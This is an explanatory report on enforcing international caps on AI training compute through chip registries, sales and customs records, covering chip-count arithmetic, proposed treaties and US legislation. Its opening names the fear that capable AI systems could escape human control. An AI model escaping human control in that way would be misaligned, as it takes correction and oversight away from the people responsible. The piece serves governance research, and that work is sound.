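# Chip registries and sales records as a way to enforce caps on AI training compute

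## Compute caps and the number of chips needed to break one

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much calculation anyone may use to train a single AI model. So far such caps exist only in proposals, several of which have been drafted since 2023 by researchers and campaigners who fear that very capable future systems could escape human control. Most are part of plans for an international agreement. All of them would be difficult to enforce because a government has to find out who is able to break the limit before they do it. One approach is to track the hardware. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised processors, and factories, dealers, customs offices and buyers all produce paperwork when those processors change hands. A chip registry would gather that paperwork into an official record of who owns each chip. How well this could work without any monitoring device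 on the chip depends first on how many chips a violator needs, and a short calculation gives that number.

The processors are AI accelerators, or AI chips. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands of multiplications and additions at once. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, consists mostly of these calculations. In a training run, developers use the chips to repeatedly feed the network data, measure its errors and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it performs well.

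Engineers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion. At a realistic pace, a single H100 would take nearly 80 years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which was modest by the standards of 2025. Developers therefore use fast connections to link many chips into a cluster that trains one model.

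Lawmakers already set training compute thresholds, which companies may exceed if they accept extra duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, places such duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). In Europe and the United States, the duties include reporting, evaluation and incident monitoring, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and regulators can quantify it.

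A cap uses the same measure to forbid the training run altogether. The strictest recent proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but because nobody can confidently predict that before training, they limit training compute instead.

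### Why count chips

People outside a data centre can't see how many FLOP a training run has used, and the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Some proposals therefore call for security features built into the chips to meter their work or report their location. Drawing on an earlier study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scher and colleagues expected in late 2025 that features able to withstand attacks by a capable government would take another two to five years to develop.

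Chips are physical objects that regulators can count. They are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $30,000 each), and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI treaties, points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and one firm makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A regulator can therefore start counting AI chips at a few factories.

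A count of this kind identifies everyone who *could* break the cap. Most of them will not intend to, and ownership records cannot distinguish a cloud company that rents out its machines from one that trains a forbidden model on them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this, and argue that a control regime has to cover anyone with enough capacity to violate an agreement. Such a regime would include measures like on-site inspectors, cameras and checks on what the chips are running. Before inspections begin, a registry has to ensure that the inspectors' list includes every large holder.

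### From a cap to a number of chips

The total work in a training run is a product of four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The number of chips a violator needs is the cap divided by that figure, or about 320 for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

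Each step up of ten in the cap multiplies the number of chips by ten, and a longer run lowers it in proportion:

| Cap (FLOP) | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year | 2 years | Price of the chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 960 | 320 | 80 | 40 | $10 million |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 800 | 400 | $100 million |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | $1 billion |
| 10^27 | 960,000 | 320,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | $10 billion |

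The prices are for buying the chips, based on the 2025 figure above, and exclude buildings, power and networking. A violator who can rent chips unnoticed would pay far less. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars.

None of these numbers is firm. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the figure of 10^15. On these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, each chip does about two and a half times as much work, and 130 H100s would break a 10^24 cap in 90 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the total counted under their draft treaty, which counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. A count of physical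 chips would also be misleading, because newer chips are faster than the H100. The usual solution is to convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, and the draft treaty defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

The length of the training run matters more than any of this, since the violator chooses it. Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run somewhat impractical, and the useful limit may be shorter still. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and a run keeps the methods it started with. A run of L years does work in proportion to L, but its methods are L years old by the end, so its effective compute is proportional to L × 3^(−L). This peaks at L = 1/ln 3, or about eleven months. Rather than run for longer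 than that, the developer would do better to start later with newer methods.

So a cautious regulator would probably plan around the one-year column, where breaking the cap takes a quarter as many chips as in the 90-day column. But the MIRI treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. If that restriction worked, old methods would stay useful for longer, and very long runs on very few chips would start to make sense.

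### The caps on offer

Proposals for a treaty with a specific compute threshold go back at least to Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Their draft had a "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, above which states would agree not to develop AI systems, and a "danger threshold", initially 10^21 FLOP, above which they would regulate them. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from four later proposals in an appendix. The table gives those figures, with two amendments based on the original texts.

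| Proposal | Cap on one training run | Runs that need approval, a licence or registration | Thresholds on speed | H100s to break the cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | above 10^22 FLOP | clusters above 16 H100-equivalents declared and monitored | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (an example figure) | none given | 10^20 FLOP/s per cluster (an example figure) | 3,200 |
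| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s; cap at 10^19 | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | regulation above 10^18 FLOP/s; cap at 10^20 on the running of a model | 320,000 |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. The appendix lists its 10^25 FLOP figure as a strict prohibition, which needs amending. The paper gives the figure as an example of an "initial ceiling" from regulatory proposals, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap contributed to both papers, so the group may have intended the stricter reading, but their text does not commit them to it.

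*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for hard limits on AI computation in both training and use. Its appendix lists a strict limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on processing speed. Aguirre applies this limit to inference, meaning the operation of a finished model, though it could easily be mistaken for a limit on cluster size. It therefore does not directly limit how many chips anyone may own.

The third plan, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), has a lower tier that requires a training licence for developers above 10^25 FLOP and a compute licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s. The same tier appears in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded. Koopmanschap and Barten give the plan's outright caps as 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s.

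The highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest, reflecting disagreement about how much room to leave. Scher and colleagues set theirs below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by then. They argue that the limit should err on the low side because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and better algorithms will make any fixed amount go further. But a lower cap is much harder to enforce, because the enforcer has to worry about a buyer with $10 million instead of one with $10 billion.

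Whether a run breaks the cap can also depend on what counts towards the total. The definition on the *Keep the Future Human* website includes data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the main run. Under a narrower definition, the same 320 chips could do a good deal of preparatory work that wouldn't count towards the cap.

### Total work and speed

Some limits in the table cap the total FLOP used in a training run, however long it takes. Others are thresholds for how many FLOP/s a cluster can perform, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Thresholds in FLOP/s are far more convenient for a registry, because an official can calculate a cluster's speed from a list of its chips on the day they arrive, whereas a run's total is complete only when the run is over.

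The compute threshold for a training run has to fit with the threshold for a data centre. Dividing the first by the second shows roughly how long a data centre just under its threshold would take to reach the training threshold. Under the Miotti plan, a data centre just below the licensing line of 10^17 FLOP/s holds about 100 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which a run needs a licence, which is a comfortable margin. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, left almost no margin. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis from an American law firm, gives the order's reporting thresholds as 10^26 FLOP for a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for a single data centre. At the same utilisation, a data centre just under the second threshold could have passed the first in about a month.

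The MIRI draft sets its cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which a single server cabinet of Nvidia's newer chips exceeds. It calculates that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap and 7.3 days to reach 10^22, the level at which a run needs approval. The draft accepts the second result on the grounds that models of that size are harmless for now. It also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which matters because many powerful models have been released for anyone to download and no treaty can recall them. By the same arithmetic, an undeclared set of sixteen H100s would pass that limit in 73 days, so even a perfect register of every cluster above the threshold would not rule out breaches of it.

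Developers could also get around a threshold on cluster size by splitting their chips among several sites. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one task. Twenty sites with sixteen H100s each would hold the 320 chips needed for a 90-day run at 10^24, and none would stand out by size. Training across slow connections is less efficient, but Fenwick points to research at Google and elsewhere that is making it more practical. He warns that developers might one day train leading models without triggering rules about single clusters. A registry therefore has to add up chips by owner as well as by site.

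### What the records would have to show

To enforce a cap, the records would need to show that nobody outside supervision holds enough chips to break it. That number, in H100-equivalents, depends on the cap and the longest training run worth worrying about.

Lower caps are much harder to enforce because breaking them takes far fewer chips. Out of a world stock of about 20 million AI chips, 320,000 is about one in 60, while 320 is about one in 60,000. Physical evidence is also much better for high caps. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably identify facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment, provided nobody is trying to hide them. A facility with 100 fits in a shipping container. Enforcement of a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 could therefore rely on satellite images to detect any quick run at a single site. At 10^24 or 10^25, the violator's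 cluster is too small for satellites to spot, so enforcement has to depend much more on records.

Every cap becomes harder to enforce over time. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a cap has to fall equally fast to keep that ability out of reach. A cap that began at 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years, and the number of untracked chips needed to break it would fall from 320,000 to 320.

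Chip records are most clearly adequate for enforcing a cap when the world's unaccounted-for chips total fewer than a violator needs, because it then does not matter who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten reason this way when they treat the number of chips with no traceable owner as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If more chips are missing than a violator needs, the cap may still be safe, but only if those chips are scattered among many holders who are not working together, and a gap in the records is poor evidence of that.

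## How a chip registry would work

To work out how many chips are unaccounted for, a government would subtract the number declared and the number destroyed from the number that factories have made. Factories can supply the production figure fairly easily. A chip registry would supply the other two by requiring sellers and owners to report whenever they sell, move or scrap chips. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2023 but disagree about which chips to cover, who should report and who should keep the list.

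### Six proposals

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described an early version of a chip registry as part of a larger scheme for checking what AI models companies and governments train. Chips would log their own activity, and inspectors would read the logs on a random sample of each company's chips. The inspectors would need a complete list to sample from, because a company could otherwise show them only chips it had not used to break the rules. Shavit therefore proposed a directory of chip owners that would track each chip from the factory to its final owner.

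Fist and Grunewald (2023) also proposed a chip registry, but to solve a narrower problem, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be. Under the proposal, BIS would collect this information through export licences, which it would normally grant as long as the exporter reported it.

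*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) outlines an international ledger of chip transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would begin with a chip registry. Later phases would add random audits and then security features on the chips. In the last phase, member states would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that do not regulate AI to an agreed standard.

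Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, but would back it with physical inspections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the only one of the six written as legal articles with deadlines, and the only one built around a compute cap.

| Proposal | Chips covered | Who reports | What they report | Who keeps the register | Penalty |
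|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | data-centre AI chips | chip factories, then later holders | each chip's number and owner | a group of governments | last holder answers for missing chips |
| Fist and Grunewald | exported chips under US controls | exporters and owners | owner; resale, loss, destruction | BIS | investigation; a block on further purchases |
| Sastry and colleagues | new chips for AI supercomputers | producers, sellers, resellers | every transfer | an international body, unnamed | liability for diversion |
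| Belfield | the most advanced AI chips | producers, sellers, resellers | transfers and owners, from factory to destruction | the US and its allies | last holder liable for diversion |
| Scher and Thiergart | chips that meet US export-control definitions | data-centre operators | owner and location | a central regulator | left out of scope |
| Scher and colleagues | clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | governments | location, type, quantity, serial numbers, connections | the treaty's technical body | loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort |

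The penalties are the least developed part. Shavit and Belfield both rely on the rule that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. This gives sellers a reason to file a transfer report, the notice that a chip has a new owner or location, because until they file it, they are responsible if the chip turns up in the wrong place. But the rule does little to make a dishonest buyer report anything, and it won't deter a company that expects to close down before anyone asks about its chips.

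### One server from factory to scrap

None of the six describes a register entry by entry. The example below combines their ideas and follows one server with eight H100s, whose chips alone cost about $240,000 at 2025 prices. It assumes a strict register in which everyone reports, however few chips they own.

A chip's registry entry begins at the factory. One plant prints the chips on a silicon disc called a wafer. Another cuts up the wafer, packages each chip with its memory and tests it. The first plant reports how many chips it sent, and the second reports how many it received, how many failed and the serial numbers of the rest. The number sent should match the number received. According to Shavit, makers often burn a serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically or through software. A number that nobody can alter or copy is harder to produce, and Sastry and colleagues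 consider it an open question how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea they mention is to identify each chip by its own physical quirks.

Nvidia then sells the eight chips to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro. Nvidia reports the sale, the server maker reports the delivery, and the two lists of serial numbers should match. After building the server, the maker also reports which eight chips are inside.

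Next, the server maker ships the server to a distributor, and both report the shipment. Officials can then make a second comparison, between the number of chips the server maker has received and the total it has shipped, returned as faulty or kept in stock. If the numbers differ, some chips have gone missing, even if each report looked fine on its own.

When a distributor sells the server to the first buyer outside the supply chain, the distributor reports the buyer's name and the delivery address, and the buyer declares the server and its location. The registry entry needs separate fields for the owner, the end user who runs the chips, and the site, because the owner, end user and site operator can be three different companies. If another company operates the site, it also reports the server's arrival, which provides an independent check on the buyer's declaration.

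Suppose the owner moves the server to a second site a year later. With no sale, there is no buyer or seller to contradict the owner. The old site's departure report should match the new site's arrival report, but a match is weak evidence if the owner runs both sites. To address this, Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of any transfer, approval by the treaty's technical body, and a chance for inspectors to watch.

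When the owner resells the server, the buyer and seller each file a transfer report, and the two reports should agree on the serial numbers, the date and the new site. If neither files a report, the register still lists the old owner and contains no discrepancy that would reveal the sale.

When chips are scrapped, the owner makes a final report, and the firm that destroyed them confirms it. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. The rules guard against false reports of destruction, which would remove working chips from the register for good. Fist and Grunewald, extrapolating from older hardware, estimate that about 5% of heavily used AI chips fail each year. In a world stock of 20 million chips, that would be a million failures a year. It would take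 320 working chips to break a 10^24 FLOP cap in 90 days, which is about one for every 3,000 of those failures.

### Counting chips or servers

A register could list servers instead of chips. It would have fewer entries, and a visitor could count servers more easily. But the chips inside a server can change. If 5% of chips fail each year, a server with eight chips has about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one within a year, and a technician will usually replace the chip and keep the server. Servers also vary in size. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, contains 72 chips, so a count of servers is a poor measure of computing power unless the register also lists each server's model.

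Listing every chip would take about 20 million entries, which is not a large database by modern standards. The registry should probably have one entry per chip and record the chip's server in that entry. Scher and colleagues ask for serial numbers "where available" and otherwise accept quantities. Belfield would also begin by tracking transfers and add individual chip numbers later. Quantities are enough to calculate totals, but an inspector can't use them to check whether the eight chips in a room are the eight that the owner declared.

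### How small a holding to ignore

Most of the proposals would exempt small owners. Fist and Grunewald suggest exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, provided such purchases stay a small part of the market. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents has a similar effect. Both rules would exempt the server in the example.

A violator would need about 4,000 such servers to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and assembling them from exempt purchases would probably attract attention. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only about 40 servers, so a plain exemption is hard to defend at that level.

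One option is to exempt small owners but require distributors to report every sale, so that officials can keep a running total for each buyer. Scher and colleagues' draft includes part of this, asking governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They considered but rejected a formal register of all such chips, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. That seems optimistic when 320 chips are enough, though they also count on whistleblowers to report new clusters.

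### Whose duty to report

Sellers are a convenient source of data for a registry because there are few of them, they already keep invoices, and most have a reputation to lose. In the supply registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, manufacturers and suppliers would report their production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Belfield thinks a minimal registry could run on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

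Six companies would be easy to supervise. An official could compare TSMC's output with Nvidia's sales and see what four of the largest buyers received. But none of the six is an independent server maker or distributor, so if Nvidia sold eight chips to Dell, the register would list Dell as the holder and would not show who received them next.

A register meant to catch violators needs reports from both buyers and sellers. Buyers know things that sellers don't, such as where the chips are now, but they are also the ones with a reason to hide chips. If only buyers report, nobody will notice when one fails to do so. Scher and colleagues propose comparing owners' declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies and server makers. For a government searching its own territory, they rate sales records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only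 somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16.

Double reporting would produce false alarms, because people make mistakes. If clerks recorded one transfer in a hundred incorrectly, a million transfers would produce 10,000 mismatches, nearly all of them innocent errors. Officials would need a way to clear these quickly, or they would learn to ignore mismatches.

### National and international registers

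The easiest registry to set up is a national one. Fist and Grunewald designed theirs so that BIS could start with a pilot and without new money from Congress. It would cover only exported chips, which makes sense for stopping smuggling but would miss many of the chips relevant to a compute cap. They cite a report that Nvidia would ship around 550,000 H100s in 2023, mainly to American firms, and the registry would not record those domestic sales.

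If a cap applies to everyone, the chip register must include everyone's chips, even those of the government that keeps it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an arrangement in which each state would tell an international organisation the number, locations and identifiers of its advanced AI chips, and would also report the machines that make chips. The draft treaty has a similar two-level design, in which each government compiles a national register and sends an update at least every 90 days.

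A government could falsify its own register. Scher and colleagues worry about this most with the United States and China, each of which would want proof that the other had declared all its chips. They suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of the sales data. They also argue that even secret government programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This argument is strong for Nvidia chips but weaker for chips that a country designs and makes at home, as China increasingly does.

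Belfield considers a register run by the United States and its allies more likely than one that includes China. These countries could track the chips their own companies make until the chips leave their territory. They could use the register to decide who may buy chips, but they couldn't show that the whole world was keeping to a cap, because they would know little about chips made elsewhere.

### The first day

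A registry can record new chips when they are made. Older chips are already in a great many places, possibly millions, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that the chips already sold limit how small a training run any such system can detect. That minimum size will fall only as old chips wear out or become outdated.

Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold. Owners would first declare their clusters, and officials would then check the declarations against records of past sales. To encourage honest declarations, Scher and colleagues propose that governments offer to buy chips or to subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored buildings. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

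Their appendix sets out a timetable for finding clusters, starting with the largest:

| Clusters larger than | Authorities monitor them by | Time for a cluster of exactly this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines are based on how long a cluster would need to break the cap, under the paper's fairly generous assumptions about chip performance. They are short enough for the smallest clusters in each band but not for the largest. A cluster of 900 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. The legal deadline is also optimistic, since governments are supposed to have registered everything within 120 days, yet the appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

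### Objections

Sastry and colleagues propose a chip registry, but think a government should first work out which private interests it would intrude on, how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse it, and whether it could exempt small consumers. In the registry's favour, they note that states already record border crossings and many payments. American businesses, for example, have to report cash receipts of more than $10,000. A registry could also be limited to chips, or quantities of chips, that private individuals rarely own. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry limited to them would not cover phones and laptops.

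A chip registry works well for enforcing high caps on training compute. Low caps are harder to enforce because any exemption for hobbyists who own a few chips also lets violators keep some chips unregistered.

Companies worry that delivery records would show competitors how fast they are expanding, where, and with whose hardware. Similar objections have damaged arms control before. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Companies should find a register of owners easier to accept than monitoring of what the chips do, since the register contains no code, data or models. Letting foreign inspectors see only samples of sales data would also reduce how much companies reveal.

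A leak from the register could be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator who collected reports on companies' use of computing power would be a uniquely attractive target for spies, and that even staff moving from the regulator to a competitor could do harm. A list of owners reveals less about the technology, but it shows where the chips are, which would be useful to thieves and to a hostile military. This exposure is partly intended in the draft treaty, which is meant to make large clusters easy to disable if a country breaks the rules. It cites the precedent of the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union confidentially exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons. Rivals could presumably do the same for data centres, but they would have to want the agreement about as badly as the two countries wanted START I.

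Cost is a weaker objection, at least for governments. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost under $1 million, and a full programme with random inspections about $11 million a year. They had roughly a million exported chips in mind, so the full programme would cost about $11 per chip per year, for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Most of the money would pay for staff. They warn that complications would raise the cost, and their estimates exclude most of the cost of the companies' own paperwork.

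A register might create a market in unregistered "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues take the term from "ghost guns", privately made firearms with no serial number. They think it would be very hard to build a secret factory that makes chips anywhere near the state of the art. An existing factory could under-report its output, though they think this is unlikely. Inspectors could guard against it by fitting instruments to the machines or checking purchases of raw materials.

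All of this concerns chips that were never declared. It doesn't help with chips that a factory declared and a later owner lost, secretly sold or wrote off as scrap. A register would probably make these chips more valuable, since a buyer with a forbidden project would pay extra for chips that nobody is looking for.

### Bills before the US Congress

American lawmakers have mostly pursued a different approach, in which the chip itself helps to reveal its location. The main bill is the Chip Security Act. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Senator Tom Cotton leads a companion bill in the Senate. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version as introduced would have given exporters 180 days to fit advanced chips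 with location verification. It would also have required them to report any chip found anywhere other than the place on its licence.

The bill's supporters think paperwork can't keep up with smuggling. Records show only what the last person to file a report chose to write. The CAIS Action Fund, a lobbying group concerned with AI safety, argues that without location checks BIS has two bad options. It can restrict exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, or it can approve more exports and accept that many will be diverted. Location checks would let a small agency concentrate on the suspicious cases.

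The best-developed way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded challenge and time its answer. Signals take longer to travel further, so a chip that should be in Europe but is in China would answer late. Belfield explains that this is harder to fake than a position the chip reports itself. Officials would still need a record of where each chip should be to tell whether it is in the wrong place.

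The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, contends that location features in chips would give attackers a new way into the systems the chips power. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking, as Newsroom America reports in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

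The bill has become less strict in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the quoted wording is clear enough. Under it, periodic audits or inventories at the end user's site count as a "chip security mechanism", so the Commerce Department could satisfy the act without any device on the chip. The department would have a year to impose the requirement instead of 180 days.

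Section 6(c) of the same text comes closest to a registry. It allows the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, though Rehman objects that it doesn't require the department to do so. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports, without requiring records or devices. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

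The Chip Security Act is most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on the website of Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would include the Act and two other measures to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. In mid-November negotiations were continuing, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Even if section 6(c) survives and the department uses it, the record would cover only exported chips, not those in American data centres.

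## What sales, customs and licence records already show

No government runs a chip registry yet, but much of the information one would collect is already recorded. Factories count what they make, listed companies publish their revenue, and exporters tell customs offices what they ship. Researchers have used the public records to estimate how many AI chips the world has and who owns them. A government could demand far more information than they had, so a registry should be able to do at least about as well. The records are most reliable at the factory and become less reliable with each sale.

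### Counting at the factory

A finished AI chip is a package that holds one or more pieces of processor silicon, called dies, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it working. The three makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC makes almost all of the dies and also dominates the last step, a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the dies and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield.

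A regulator with access to these companies' books could count the same chips three times, as dies, as memory stacks and as finished chips. Each H100 contains one die and five working stacks of memory, so a plant that reports 100,000 finished H100s should have received at least 100,000 good dies and 500,000 stacks. If it received many more than that, and the surplus is neither in stock nor scrapped, somebody has probably packaged chips without reporting them.

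Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does a rough version of this with public data. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes how to convert chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they use. The dataset covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Methodology*, and leaves out Chinese designers.

Even a manufacturer's own count needs a clear unit. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million of its Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip has two, so Nvidia had shipped three million chips.

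The factory's customer may also differ from the company that will use the chips. Nvidia designs chips to sell to others. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, but Broadcom orders them from the manufacturer and sells them to Google. TSMC's order book would list these chips under Broadcom.

### The sales channel

Nvidia sells some complete servers, but most of its chips reach their users inside servers that other companies have built. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of the company's data-centre revenue. For most of the rest, the first invoice names a server maker that will own the chips for a short time. Each company in the chain knows its own supplier and customer:

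| Who keeps the books | What they show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | dies and packages made, by design | every buyer after the chip's designer |
| Chip designer or its partner | chips sold, by model and price; first buyer | later buyers, except where the designer asks |
| Server maker | which chips went into which server; next buyer | resale |
| Distributor | name on the order; delivery address | the end user, if someone else placed the order |
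| Owner | present site, spares and failures | anything the owner chooses to hide |
| Customs office | quantity, value and stated destination | sales within a country |

Nvidia regularly tells investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI argues in the *Methodology* for its ownership data that this share must include chips bought through server makers, because direct purchases alone could hardly account for that much. So when Nvidia sells chips, it must have some idea of where they will end up. A regulator could ask Nvidia for the customer names behind its estimate and compare them with the server makers' invoices.

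A second problem is that a chip designer records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, and the chips may take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start work. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist companies that rent out AI chips, owned the equivalent of about 852,000 H100s at that point and had about 781,000 running. The roughly 70,000 others are more than twice what a violator would need to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. They were presumably just waiting for electricity, but a registry that listed only working data centres would miss them.

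### Estimating the world's stock

The best public attempt to count AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated sales. It covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. Most of these companies don't publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI therefore works backwards from the accounts:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

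Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue for the year to January 2025. To estimate how many chips it sold, Epoch AI removes a few per cent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices. For the H100 and the similar H200, the range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, so every $10 billion of revenue from them could represent between about 310,000 and 400,000 chips.

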